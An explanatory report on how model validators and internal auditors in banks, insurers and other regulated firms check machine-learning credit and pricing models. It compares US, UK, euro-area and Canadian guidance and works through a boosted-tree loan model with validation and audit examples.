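# How model validators and internal auditors oversee AI decisions in finance and other regulated sectors

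## Who checks an AI system inside a regulated firm

Banks, insurers and other regulated firms use statistical models, and increasingly machine learning, to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which payments to stop. Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong, or from a sound model used for a purpose it does not suit. Two groups inside the firm, separate from the people who build and use the models, work to reduce this risk. Model validators are specialists who test whether a model is sound and fit for its use. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board's audit committee and judge whether the firm's controls, including validation, work.

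American bank supervisors define model risk a little more narrowly. In the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued in April 2026, the term covers "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. But when a bank wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, the harm to the borrower may never show in the bank's accounts. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025) lists unfair discrimination against borrowers, alongside financial loss, among the possible results of weak controls. The wider sense seems more useful for systems that make decisions about people.

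### The three lines

Firms usually divide this work into three lines, also called the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, describes them in its guidelines *Corporate governance* (2026). The first line is the business, which owns and manages the risks it takes. For a loan book, that means the lending department. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which identify, measure and report risk independently of the business. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board assurance that the whole arrangement is effective and that staff apply the policies consistently.

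Model validators normally sit in the second line. Some banks place model developers in the lending business, and others place them in the risk department with the validators. The US agencies do not prescribe a structure. They hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the firm is organised, though they also name misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest to manage.

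The rules for internal audit are stricter. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), auditors may examine any record in the bank and take their findings directly to the board, but they should not help design, select or operate controls. An auditor who helped write the validation policy could not credibly report that it is good.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, maintains a general version of the three lines model as one of its *Statements of Position* and updated it on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes it as a framework of principles for organisations of different sizes and regulatory settings, so an insurer can apply it as readily as a bank. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the governance writer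 Marks notes that second-line teams oversaw the first line in the 2020 version but now provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". He argues that this description could put finance, information security and even production supervisors in the second line, which he would rather have kept for assurance providers who report to management. Model validators fit his narrower description well, so the dispute is mostly about other teams. But it does point to a hazard for validators, because one who gives a developer a lot of support during design ends up testing a model that is partly his own work.

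### One credit model, from design to audit

Suppose a bank wants to estimate how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. Its developers collect records of past loans over several years, including what the bank knew about each borrower on the day of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the American nonprofit drafted in discussion with banks, lists the usual inputs from credit-bureau records: payment history, the share of available credit already in use, the length and mix of past credit, and recent new accounts.

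The developers then fit gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about an applicant (is income above 30,000? did the applicant miss a payment last year?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees one after another. The algorithm fits the first tree, measures where the estimates miss, fits a second tree to the remaining error, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the total, and repeats this, often several hundred times. In symbols, the score of an applicant x is

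F(x) = F₀ + η · [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)]

where F₀ is a starting value that reflects the average default rate, each h is one tree, M is the number of trees and η is the fraction. The estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))).

Job titles and the exact split of duties vary between banks, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Who | Receives | Produces | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
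| Developer | A business purpose; past loans and their outcomes | The model, test results, documentation | Data, inputs and algorithm |
| Model validator | The model, its data and its documentation | A report on weaknesses, limits and necessary repairs | Whether to recommend the model, and on what conditions |
| Approver, often a committee | The validator's report and the business case | A recorded approval or refusal | Whether the model goes into use |
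| Lending staff | An estimate for each applicant | Loan offers and refusals | Individual cases, within the bank's policy |
| Monitoring team | New applications and, later, repayment records | Regular performance reports | When to raise an alarm |
| Internal auditor | Policies, validation files, any other record | A report to the audit committee | What to examine and how serious a failing is, but not whether to approve a model |

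The developer's tests include a run on loans held back from the fitting, and another on loans from a later period. Some of the persuading starts before there is a model to test. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed a data engineer at a major bank who described having to convince a "model risk officer" of the reason for a model and of the grounds for thinking it free of bias. In heavily regulated industries, they found, developers and compliance staff sometimes write a paper together that sets out what each input means and why its use breaks no law. (Hong and colleagues call these compliance staff "auditors". They are not internal auditors in the third-line sense.)

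The validator repeats or extends the tests, questions the design and choice of data, and often builds a simpler model for comparison. This work has little effect unless the validator has the standing to get a model changed, which supervisors include in the term "effective challenge". Validation generally comes before first use. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, they call it sound practice to tell the people concerned about the model's limits and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

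Once the model is in use, its estimate is only one part of the decision. In an example from FinRegLab, a lender automatically approves applicants with credit scores of 700 or more, rejects those below 600 and looks further into the ones between. Fixed rules and human judgement can override the score at either end, so a validator who tests the model alone will not learn what happens to applicants. If the lender later begins to use the same estimates to set credit limits, the first validation does not cover that use, even though the formula has not changed.

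Monitoring has a built-in delay. A bank that grants a loan in March cannot tell until the following March whether a one-year estimate was right, and it never finds out for applicants it refused. Monitoring teams therefore also watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the mix of people who apply.

Validators and auditors examine the same fault differently. Suppose a bank built its model using only loans from years of low unemployment. The validator can test the model on loans from a downturn, if the bank has any, and report that it underestimates defaults in bad years. The auditor reviews the validator's file and checks whether the bank's policy required that test, whether the validator had the data and time to run it, whether anyone fixed the fault by the agreed date, and whether the bank's inventory of models includes this one.

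Under US guidance, internal audit "would generally not duplicate" model development or validation, but the boundary is flexible. The Basel Committee includes the approval and maintenance of risk models in the scope of audit, along with checks on whether the models' data sources are consistent, timely, independent and reliable. A professional standard reproduced in The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) requires the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. Auditors can build on good validation, but they have to do more work themselves where they find little of it.

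That second situation may be common for credit models of this type. De Palma and colleagues, who all work for the Italian bank UniCredit, write that validation teams have so far concentrated on regulatory models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. They say that machine-learning credit models outside that group receive limited second-line oversight, leaving internal audit to deal with the remaining risk. They therefore propose that auditors test the model's design and performance, which comes close to validation. These are the views of practitioners in one banking group, writing in their own names, so we can't tell from them how widespread the gap is. But where auditors do fill it, no independent group remains inside the firm to check the work they have taken over.

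### Why machine learning made the checks harder

Before machine learning, the same bank might have used a scorecard that multiplied each of ten inputs by a fixed weight and added the results. An extra 2,000 of income moved the score by the same amount for every applicant. A validator could read all ten weights on one page and check whether the direction and size of each made sense.

The boosted trees have no such weights. Each tree is a sequence of questions, so the effect of income depends on the answers to the other questions. An extra 2,000 of income may lower the estimate a good deal for someone with a short credit history and leave it unchanged for someone else. Statisticians call this an interaction. A model with many inputs has too many possible interactions for anyone to review one at a time. Ten inputs form 45 possible pairs, but 300 inputs form 44,850, and a tree with six questions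 in a row can combine six inputs at once.

Lenders accept the complication because machine learning can be profitable. FinRegLab expects it to detect finer patterns and to help with applicants whom older models assess badly. As of 2020, about 12.5 percent of American adults had too little credit history to receive the most common credit scores. FinRegLab concedes that established ways of managing traditional models do not always work for machine learning, but it considers the problems manageable and notes that many also arose with earlier models. This view is reasonable, but it comes from a document written with banks that want to use the technology.

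Frequent retraining can make a validation out of date before it is finished. *PDx* (2025) proposes an automated system for forecasting defaults in digital lending. Because models left unchanged lose accuracy as borrowers' behaviour shifts, the system combines monitoring, retraining and validation in one continuous process. Ordinary boosted-tree models change only when somebody refits them, so validators have a definite time to check them, but each refit can produce several hundred new trees. If a bank refits its model every month and a full validation takes three months, the validator's report describes a model the bank no longer uses. The bank then has to decide which changes are small enough for a lighter check.

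Models bought from vendors are in one respect the hardest to check, because the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The US agencies still expect the bank to understand the product's design and track its results. Small lenders probably buy models more often than large ones because they have fewer modellers, yet much of the published advice is aimed at larger banks. The covering letter to the US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and FinRegLab's framework reflects the experience of large banks that build their models in house.

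### Explanations in plain words

When a model has no page of weights to read, validators rely on explanations of how it gets from its inputs to its output. An interpretable model, such as the ten-input scorecard, needs no separate explanation because its own structure shows how it reaches an output. Hong and colleagues note, however, that even a transparent model becomes hard for people to follow when it has very many variables or rules. For the boosted trees, someone has to apply a separate method after the model is built. This produces a post hoc explanation, a second calculation that can misdescribe the model's own.

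A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the inputs by their influence across all applicants. A validator who found the month of application near the top would want to know why. A local explanation concerns a single output. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8 percent, and an applicant's estimate is 9 percent. The two common types of local explanation treat this case differently.

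Feature attribution assigns each input a share of a model's output. If the average applicant's risk is 4 percent and this applicant's is 9 percent, the five-point difference might consist of 3 points for heavy use of existing credit, 2 for a missed payment and 0.5 for low income, minus 0.5 for a long credit history. The best-known method, SHAP, calculates each share by averaging the input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have altered the result, such as "with 2,000 more income you would have been approved."

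These two accounts can both be correct even when they seem to conflict. The attribution compares the applicant with an average one and assigns income only half a point, yet a modest rise in income may be enough to bring the estimate below 8 percent. The attribution is more useful to a validator who wants to know what drives the estimates, while the counterfactual is more useful to the refused customer and the bank's sales staff. The head of AI at one bank told Hong and colleagues that customer representatives, who have an interest in granting more loans, look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. A validator has reason to be wary of that use, because an employee who knows which input would change the result may be tempted to change it without reducing the risk.

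### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on whether validators and auditors can do all this varies widely in kind. Official texts show what supervisors or professional bodies ask for, not what firms do. In the US, practice could differ considerably from the guidance, because the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Mathematical theory can establish that an explanation method must fail under certain conditions, however careful its user, but it cannot establish how often a real loan book meets those conditions.

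Experiments can show that an explanation changed what people understood or decided, but the results may not carry over to a bank if the participants were students or online workers rather than validators. Interviews reach people in the job, but usually only a few. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of them described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. A sample like that can prove that a practice exists but gives almost no evidence of how common it is. Surveys provide counts, but they rely on what respondents say about their own firms, and a head of audit has some reason to describe the department as competent. Inspection reports, enforcement orders and accounts of failures come closest to what happened in firms, and they often draw on internal documents. They are also the most selective,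 since supervisors mostly publish the bad cases and a fault that a validator caught before launch seldom leaves a public record.

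## What official guidance asks validators to check

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the main American guidance for model validators. Bankers usually call it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, but the OCC's number for it is Bulletin 2026-13. It replaces SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which had been the standard reference for fifteen years.

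The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. Validators of loan models at national banks have therefore lost guidance specific to their kind of model and now work from general principles.

Those principles take up twelve pages, down from twenty-one in 2011, and the agencies word them more softly. In 2011 they told banks what they "should" do, whereas in 2026 they mostly describe what "sound practice involves" and state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. According to a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. For banks with less than $30 billion in assets, the agencies expect the guidance to be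 relevant only where models are unusually widespread or complex.

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules fall outside |
| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions, damaged reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review cycle | Every model at least once a year | Depends on purpose, method, changes and data |
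| Serious faults | No use, or use under very tight constraints; rejection if the fault is too severe to fix | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in development or use, and no stake in the verdict | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, scaled to size | Mainly those above $30 billion |

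The narrower 2026 definition of a model matters for a lender with automatic cut-offs, like the one in FinRegLab's example. Cut-offs are fixed rules, so they would probably fall outside the definition. A validator who follows it strictly would then not have to check whether 600 is the right cut-off score.

### Materiality and effective challenge

How much checking a model gets depends on its materiality, which the agencies base on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan book. Purpose requires judgement, with models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk ranking above models that do neither. A model that prices two billion dollars of personal loans would call for a full validation, while one that picks which customers receive a brochure might need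 only an entry in the bank's inventory and an occasional check on whether its use has grown.

The agencies treat a model's inherent risk separately. This risk is higher when a model is more complex, makes more assumptions or uses poor data, so boosted trees have more inherent risk than a ten-input scorecard on the same loan book.

The materiality rating also needs to be checked, because the bank rates its own models. The agencies' descriptions of exposure and purpose do not mention harm to applicants. A model used to make small loans to a few thousand people with short credit histories would rate low by portfolio size even if it misjudged most of them. Discrimination law would still apply to that model, but a validator going by the materiality rating alone would not review it.

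Rating models one at a time can also miss risks that several models share. If the loan model, the credit-limit model and the model for expected losses all use the same credit-bureau score, a fault in that score affects all three, but validators reviewing each model separately might call it minor each time. The agencies therefore want banks to assess model risk in aggregate too. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, overlapping dependence on vendors is one way smaller banks build up this kind of risk without noticing.

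In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC held that effective challenge, the kind of review that gets a model changed, depends on incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 version replaces incentives with independence and keeps the substance of competence and influence, which it calls expertise and organisational standing. The 2011 text was more concrete about what effective challenge requires. In it, the agencies wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. In 2026 they mention incentives only as a possible conflict of interest.

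The agencies' statement that rigour counts for more than organisational structure has a precedent. In 2011 they wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes, including a pattern of cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation. A head of validation could easily count these cases. If the team reviewed sixty models last year and none changed as a result, either the developers are very good or the validators have no influence, and someone reading the files could usually tell which.

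The 2011 text also explains why a bank cannot leave the challenge to the people who use a model. Users are less likely to question a result that favours them. Lending staff on commission will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants but have little reason to object when it accepts too many.

### Conceptual soundness of the credit model

A validator judges conceptual soundness by examining whether the design, data and assumptions suit the purpose, and whether the developer's own tests were good enough. The personal-loan model's data lack repayment results for refused applicants, and the validator has to weigh that gap. The validator also looks for leakage, meaning an input that contains information from after the lending decision. For example, a field that counts calls from the collections department would predict default very well in old records but would be empty for every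 new applicant.

The method is harder to judge. A validator can dispute the market assumptions behind an option-pricing formula one at a time, but boosted trees are not derived from any theory of why people default. The agencies accept that evaluating theory is sometimes of little practical use, and say a validator may then turn to "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They do not define those measures or say how accurate one has to be, so each bank has to set its own standard.

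One such measure is a chart of the estimated risk as income rises and every other input stays fixed. If the risk rises between incomes of 40,000 and 45,000, the bank may have very few past loans in that range, or the trees may reflect a pattern specific to a group such as seasonal workers. The validator can ask the developer to justify the rise or to refit the model under a constraint that prevents it.

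The 2011 text describes these tests in more detail, and its advice remains usable. The Federal Reserve recommended changing single inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, changing several inputs together to reveal unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find where a model stops being reliable. Boosted trees are prone to jumps because each split has a sharp threshold. Applicants with incomes of 29,999 and 30,001 can go down different branches. A single tree changes the total very little, but if fifty trees split at 30,000, two almost identical people can receive clearly different estimates.

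Benchmarking compares the model with an alternative. The validator might run the bank's old scorecard on the same 10,000 applicants and find that the two models would make the same decision for 9,300 of them. The validator would then study the other 700, first by reading a sample of the files and later by checking how those who got loans repaid. In 2011 the agencies warned that a disagreement does not prove the newer model wrong, and that close agreement can give false comfort. The warning about agreement seems especially relevant here, because if the developers fitted both models only to loans from years of low unemployment, the models will share that fault and still agree. A benchmark from outside the bank, such as a credit bureau's own score, gives some protection against that.

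### Monitoring and outcomes analysis

Once the model is in use, monitoring is meant to check whether it still performs as expected while products, customers and markets change. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank verifies that its data feeds are accurate, that only approved staff can alter the code, and that a log records every change. The agencies also asked banks to analyse overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. They regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that keep improving the results, as a sign that the model needs revision. The 2026 text has no passage on overrides. This is unfortunate, particularly for credit models, because when a loan officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank eventually learns how such a person repays, and it has few other ways to find out.

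Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. It usually takes the form of back-testing, which uses data from a period that played no part in development. The validator waits as long as the forecast runs, which is a year for this model. The 2011 text states explicitly that good results on loans held back during development are no substitute for back-testing. It also recommends early-warning measures in the meantime. For personal loans, one such measure would be the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

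The two kinds of check can disagree. To see whether the mix of applicants has changed, lenders commonly calculate a population stability index. They sort applicants into score bands and compare the share in each band at development, e, with the share now, a:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
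| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| High | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

As a rule of thumb, lenders read a value under 0.10 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, but the American guidance sets no such thresholds. This model passes at 0.063, although the share of low-scoring applicants has grown by half. If 13 percent of applicants had moved from the high band to the low one, instead of 10 percent, the index would have been 0.104 and someone would have had to investigate.

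Now take a year of results for 10,000 loans that the bank granted. The model's average estimate was 3 percent, which implies 300 defaults, but 360 borrowers defaulted. If every loan carried the same 3 percent risk and defaults were independent of one another, the standard error of the count (the typical size of its chance variation) would be

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

The excess of 60 is then about 3.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in fewer than one in a thousand such loan books, so the model fails the calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates.

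The stability index could not have detected this because repayment does not enter its formula. A ranking test might have missed it too, because if every borrower's true risk rose by a fifth, their order from safest to riskiest would stay the same. The 2011 guidance makes the general point that some tests suit relative ranking and others suit absolute accuracy, and it calls for a range of tests.

But the figure of 3.5 standard errors overstates the evidence against the formula, because defaults are not fully independent. A factory closure or a rise in interest rates affects many borrowers at once. If the outcomes of any two loans have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of defaults grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of loans. With 10,000 loans and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is about 11, and the standard error rises from 17 to 57. The excess of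 60 defaults is then hardly more than one standard error, so a bad year could explain it even if the formula has no fault.

The validator then needs other evidence to explain the excess defaults. A rise in defaults at other lenders would suggest a general downturn. But if the excess comes mostly from one score band, or from loans sold through one broker, a downturn is a poor explanation. In either case, the bank expected a sixth fewer defaults than it got, and someone has to decide how to respond.

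The agencies name adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses. The simplest recalibration here adds about 0.19 to F₀, the starting value in the model's formula, which turns an estimate of 3 percent into 3.6. This doesn't change the ranking of applicants, but if the bank refuses anyone above 8 percent, it will now also refuse applicants whose old estimates were between roughly 6.7 and 8 percent. In 2011 the Federal Reserve recommended that banks making changes of this kind test the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes, and think again if the adjusted one does no better.

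### Models bought from vendors

A validator can carry out only part of this programme on a model the bank has bought. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model, including the data the vendor used to develop it. They allow outside parties to validate the model, and they want the bank to document and justify any customisation. In 2011 they also said that a small bank might not need its own modellers, provided it chose models and variables that suited its business.

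In practice, the validator asks the vendor which borrowers and years the model was built on and how the vendor defined default. A model built to predict which credit-card customers will fall 90 days behind may do badly on personal loans if the bank defines default as 60 days. The validator can back-test the model, or change one input at a time to see how the estimate responds, without access to the code. Searching for leakage usually requires the code, because the vendor may not disclose every field it used.

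Vendors may also update their systems without telling clients. Validators can easily check for this by submitting the same several hundred invented applicants to the vendor's system every month. If the estimates differ from the previous month's, the vendor has changed something, and the validator can ask what.

### Relief for banks, or less leverage for validators

Supporters of the 2026 text describe it as proportionate. The consultancy CRA, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), calls it the agencies' first reset of their approach to model risk since 2011. The Mondaq commentary describes it more as a refinement that lets a bank focus most of its validation effort on the models with the largest business impact. The commentary adds that a bank below the 30-billion threshold is not automatically exempt, since the principles can still apply if it uses complex credit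 models or relies heavily on vendors.

A bank that spends five working days a year validating each of its 400 models uses 2,000 days, or about nine full-time validators. If 250 of those models are immaterial and need only a one-day check, the total falls to 1,000 days. Validators could spend the 1,000 days saved on the boosted trees used to decide who gets a loan. The OCC had moved toward this kind of relief before the new text. Its bulletin cites a 2025 statement that OCC guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

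The argument that validators lose leverage rests on comparing the old and new texts. Suppose a validator finds a serious fault a week before the launch of a new loan product. Under the old text, she could show the head of lending guidance from two federal agencies that the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints. The new text tells banks that corrective action "may be warranted", and he can reply that examiners will not criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. A bank can also spend less on validation by lowering a model's materiality rating, which it sets itself.

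There is dispute over how binding the old guidance, SR 11-7, was. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged it to be a rule in substance even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. The article expects examiners to keep asking banks about effective challenge. It mainly criticizes the agencies for leaving generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 text, but agrees with the OCC on removing a framework that did not fit those systems. It also reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as room for responsible innovation.

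The case for relief seems strong for minor models. For important ones, the outcome probably depends on each bank's written policy. A bank that copied the 2011 wording on rejected models into its policy keeps that rule until someone rewrites it, and its validators can still cite it. In 2011 the agencies proposed counting the models changed or refused after validation. Comparing that count before and after April 2026 would provide useful evidence, but six months is too short for the comparison.

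### The United Kingdom, the euro area and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, takes a broader view of what validators should cover. Its *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, covers every type of model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. According to the PRA's *PS6/23*, however, it applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. The personal-loan model is therefore within scope at such a bank, even if it has nothing to do with capital, but not at a small lender without that permission.

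The PRA (2026) amended the statement in April 2026. At the same time, under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), firms with internal-model permission began to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well. The PRA deals with AI to the extent that it raises questions about models in general. The 2023 text lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it rates a model's complexity. A model that is hard to explain can therefore receive closer validation, but the PRA does not prescribe a method of explanation.

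The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, gives the most specific guidance on machine learning of these authorities. In July 2025 the ECB (2025) added a machine-learning section to its guide to internal models, focusing on "governance, data maintenance, mathematical methods, explainability and model use". In June 2026 the ECB (2026) removed the material on credit conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw, and stressed that all its guides are non-binding. The machine-learning section remained in the guide, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a technical note by the consultancy Management Solutions.

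According to iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a risk consultancy's account of the guide, validators have to judge whether a model's complexity is justified and whether its results hold up under other reasonable settings and other random seeds. A random seed is the arbitrary number that starts the computer's random choices during fitting. For the personal-loan model, the validator could refit the trees twenty times with twenty seeds. If one applicant's estimate ranges from 7.6 to 8.5 percent and the bank refuses people above 8 percent, the choice of seed could decide whether that person gets the loan. All twenty versions might have the same overall accuracy, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

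Validators also have to use explanation tools to find out where a model works badly and why its performance has deteriorated. They have to review the suitability of these tools at least once a year. The 2026 American text has no equivalent requirements. According to Management Solutions, the ECB's reasoning is that some explanation tools are themselves models, with limits that the bank has to document.

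According to iason, the ECB expects a bank to treat its first move from a traditional model to machine learning as a material change, and to watch for small automatic updates that together amount to one. A bank may not split a large change into smaller ones to avoid that label. The rule would apply to the monthly refits described earlier, where no single update looks important but after a year the model may have little in common with the one the validators tested.

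Although the ECB's guide is non-binding, it interprets binding EU law on capital, and a bank needs the supervisor's permission to use these models. Validators have considerable influence because their doubts could lead the bank to lose that permission. But the guide covers only models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. A machine-learning model that decides who gets a loan can fall outside it, which is consistent with the gap that De Palma and colleagues described in Italian validation teams.

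Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. It has neither the size threshold in the American guidance nor the ECB's restriction to capital models.

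### Insurance and medicines

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published comparable guidance for European insurers in August 2025, in an opinion on AI governance and risk management addressed to national supervisors. The opinion covers AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. Because the Act classes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk, the opinion matters most for uses such as motor insurance pricing and claims handling. It asks insurers to be able to explain results meaningfully and to fit the explanation to the audience. An auditor may need an account of how the whole system works, while a customer needs a simple reason for a higher premium. Where a full explanation is not possible, the authority looks to other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

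The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing are more prescriptive. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add a section on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. For critical uses, the draft allowed only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Before testing, manufacturers would have to set acceptance criteria that require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. They would also have to keep the test data independent of the training data.

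The draft went further on explanations than the American text does for banks. It called for a record, during testing, of the features that contributed to each classification, and named SHAP and heat maps as suitable techniques. For a camera system that rejects cracked tablets, a heat map marks the parts of the image that most affected the decision, so a reviewer can see whether they lie on the crack or on a scratch in the conveyor belt. A credit validator can't check an explanation this way, because nobody can point to the true reason why a borrower will default next year.

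## What standards and laws ask internal auditors to check

Under SR 26-2, internal auditors would generally leave validation to others and evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are "rigorous and effective" and whether staff carry out the related policies. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies devote only two sentences to the auditors' role.

Validation can follow a bank's policy without being rigorous. Suppose the policy requires only a yearly check of how well the personal-loan model ranks applicants. Validators who do this comply with the policy, but they could miss the 60 excess defaults described earlier. An auditor who only compares the files with the policy will find nothing wrong. To judge rigour, she has to know enough about validation to notice that the policy lacks a calibration check.

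She only has to report the gap in the policy, and the validators then run the missing check. But two sentences contain few criteria for her to judge by, so she takes most of them from her profession's standards, the bank's own policies and the law.

### Professional standards and the duty of competence

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply to anyone who provides internal audit services in any industry, whether employee or outside contractor. They took effect on 9 January 2025 and contain 52 standards under 15 principles, by the count in Wolters Kluwer's *Domains I and IV*. The requirements use "must" for mandatory practices, and the rest of the text uses "should" and "may" for common or preferred ones. If an audit department cannot meet a requirement, it must achieve the intent another way, and the head of audit must document why. The Standards are not law, but they are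 worded more firmly than anything the American agencies now address to validators.

Under Standard 3.1, auditors "must possess or obtain" the competencies their work requires, and may take on only services for which they have or can attain them (quoted in The IIA, *What new competencies are required by the updated Standards?*, 2024). The head of audit must also make sure that the department as a whole has the skills to fulfil its mandate (Wolters Kluwer, 2024). A department that audits the personal-loan model therefore needs access to someone who understands boosted trees, though not every auditor has to. It can train a member of staff, hire a specialist or decline the engagement. If it declines, the audit committee has no independent assurance about a model that decides thousands of loans, and the head of audit should tell the committee so.

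The Standards also cover the criteria for each engagement, which the auditor uses to judge what she finds. Without criteria, her view that a validation is weak is only an opinion. Criteria for AI are scarce. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for practitioners, reports a common view that no clear standard exists for AI audits, which makes some auditors hesitant to take them on. ISO 42006, a recent international standard, sets requirements for auditing a firm's system for managing AI, but it does not cover assurance of an individual AI system such as the loan model.

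The IIA describes its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) as practical guidance on understanding AI risks and identifying the controls that manage them. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, who all work for the consultancy Protiviti, summarise it in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* (2025). They say the framework stresses audit trails, logs and documentation, and suggests that auditors check whether users get meaningful explanations. It does not prescribe a method of explanation, so the auditor still has to decide what counts as a good enough explanation of the loan model.

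### An audit of the credit model, step by step

Suppose the bank has 400 models, and its audit committee wants assurance on how the bank controls them, with the personal-loan model as the main case. The auditor could sensibly start with the inventory. If she works only from its entries, she can confirm only that the listed models exist. To find unlisted ones, she has to start from another source, such as vendor invoices or the programs that send numbers to the lending system, and trace each item back to an entry. If three of forty programs have no entry, probably no validator has looked at those three, even if the other files are good.

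Next she recalculates the loan model's materiality rating under the bank's own rules, using the current loan book rather than the one at the model's launch. She also lists every model whose rating fell in the past year and who proposed and approved each change. If the lending department proposed a downgrade a month before an expensive validation, she should ask why.

The working files are better evidence of a validator's independence than the reporting lines on an organisation chart. The auditor looks for the validator's name in the development records and compares the draft validation report with the final one. If a fault was rated serious in the draft and moderate in the final report, she looks for the test result that justified the change. She also traces several of the report's claims back to their source. For example, a claim that the model gives similar estimates under different random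 seeds should be backed by a file with the results of the refits. If nobody can find that file, the bank has no evidence for the claim, even though it may be true.

The auditor then examines how validators' findings were closed. Suppose the bank closed 30 findings in the past year. For 18 of them, the file contains a repeated test that the model now passes. For seven, it contains only a memo in which the developer promises a repair, so those findings are probably unresolved. For the other five, a manager accepted the risk, which may be acceptable if the manager had the authority to do so and knew how large the risk was.

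Access and change logs show whether the model in use is the one the validators approved. Software can compute a short digital fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file is altered even slightly. If the approved file and the file in the lending system have different fingerprints, someone has changed the model since approval. The auditor matches every logged change to a written approval and checks that no developer can release their own change alone.

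Retraining complicates this step because successive versions of a model can treat the same input differently, as Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) point out in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document from the French bank and insurance supervisor ACPR. They recommend that firms archive every version they have used. The auditor can test the archive by picking a refusal from eight months ago and asking the bank to reproduce the estimate.

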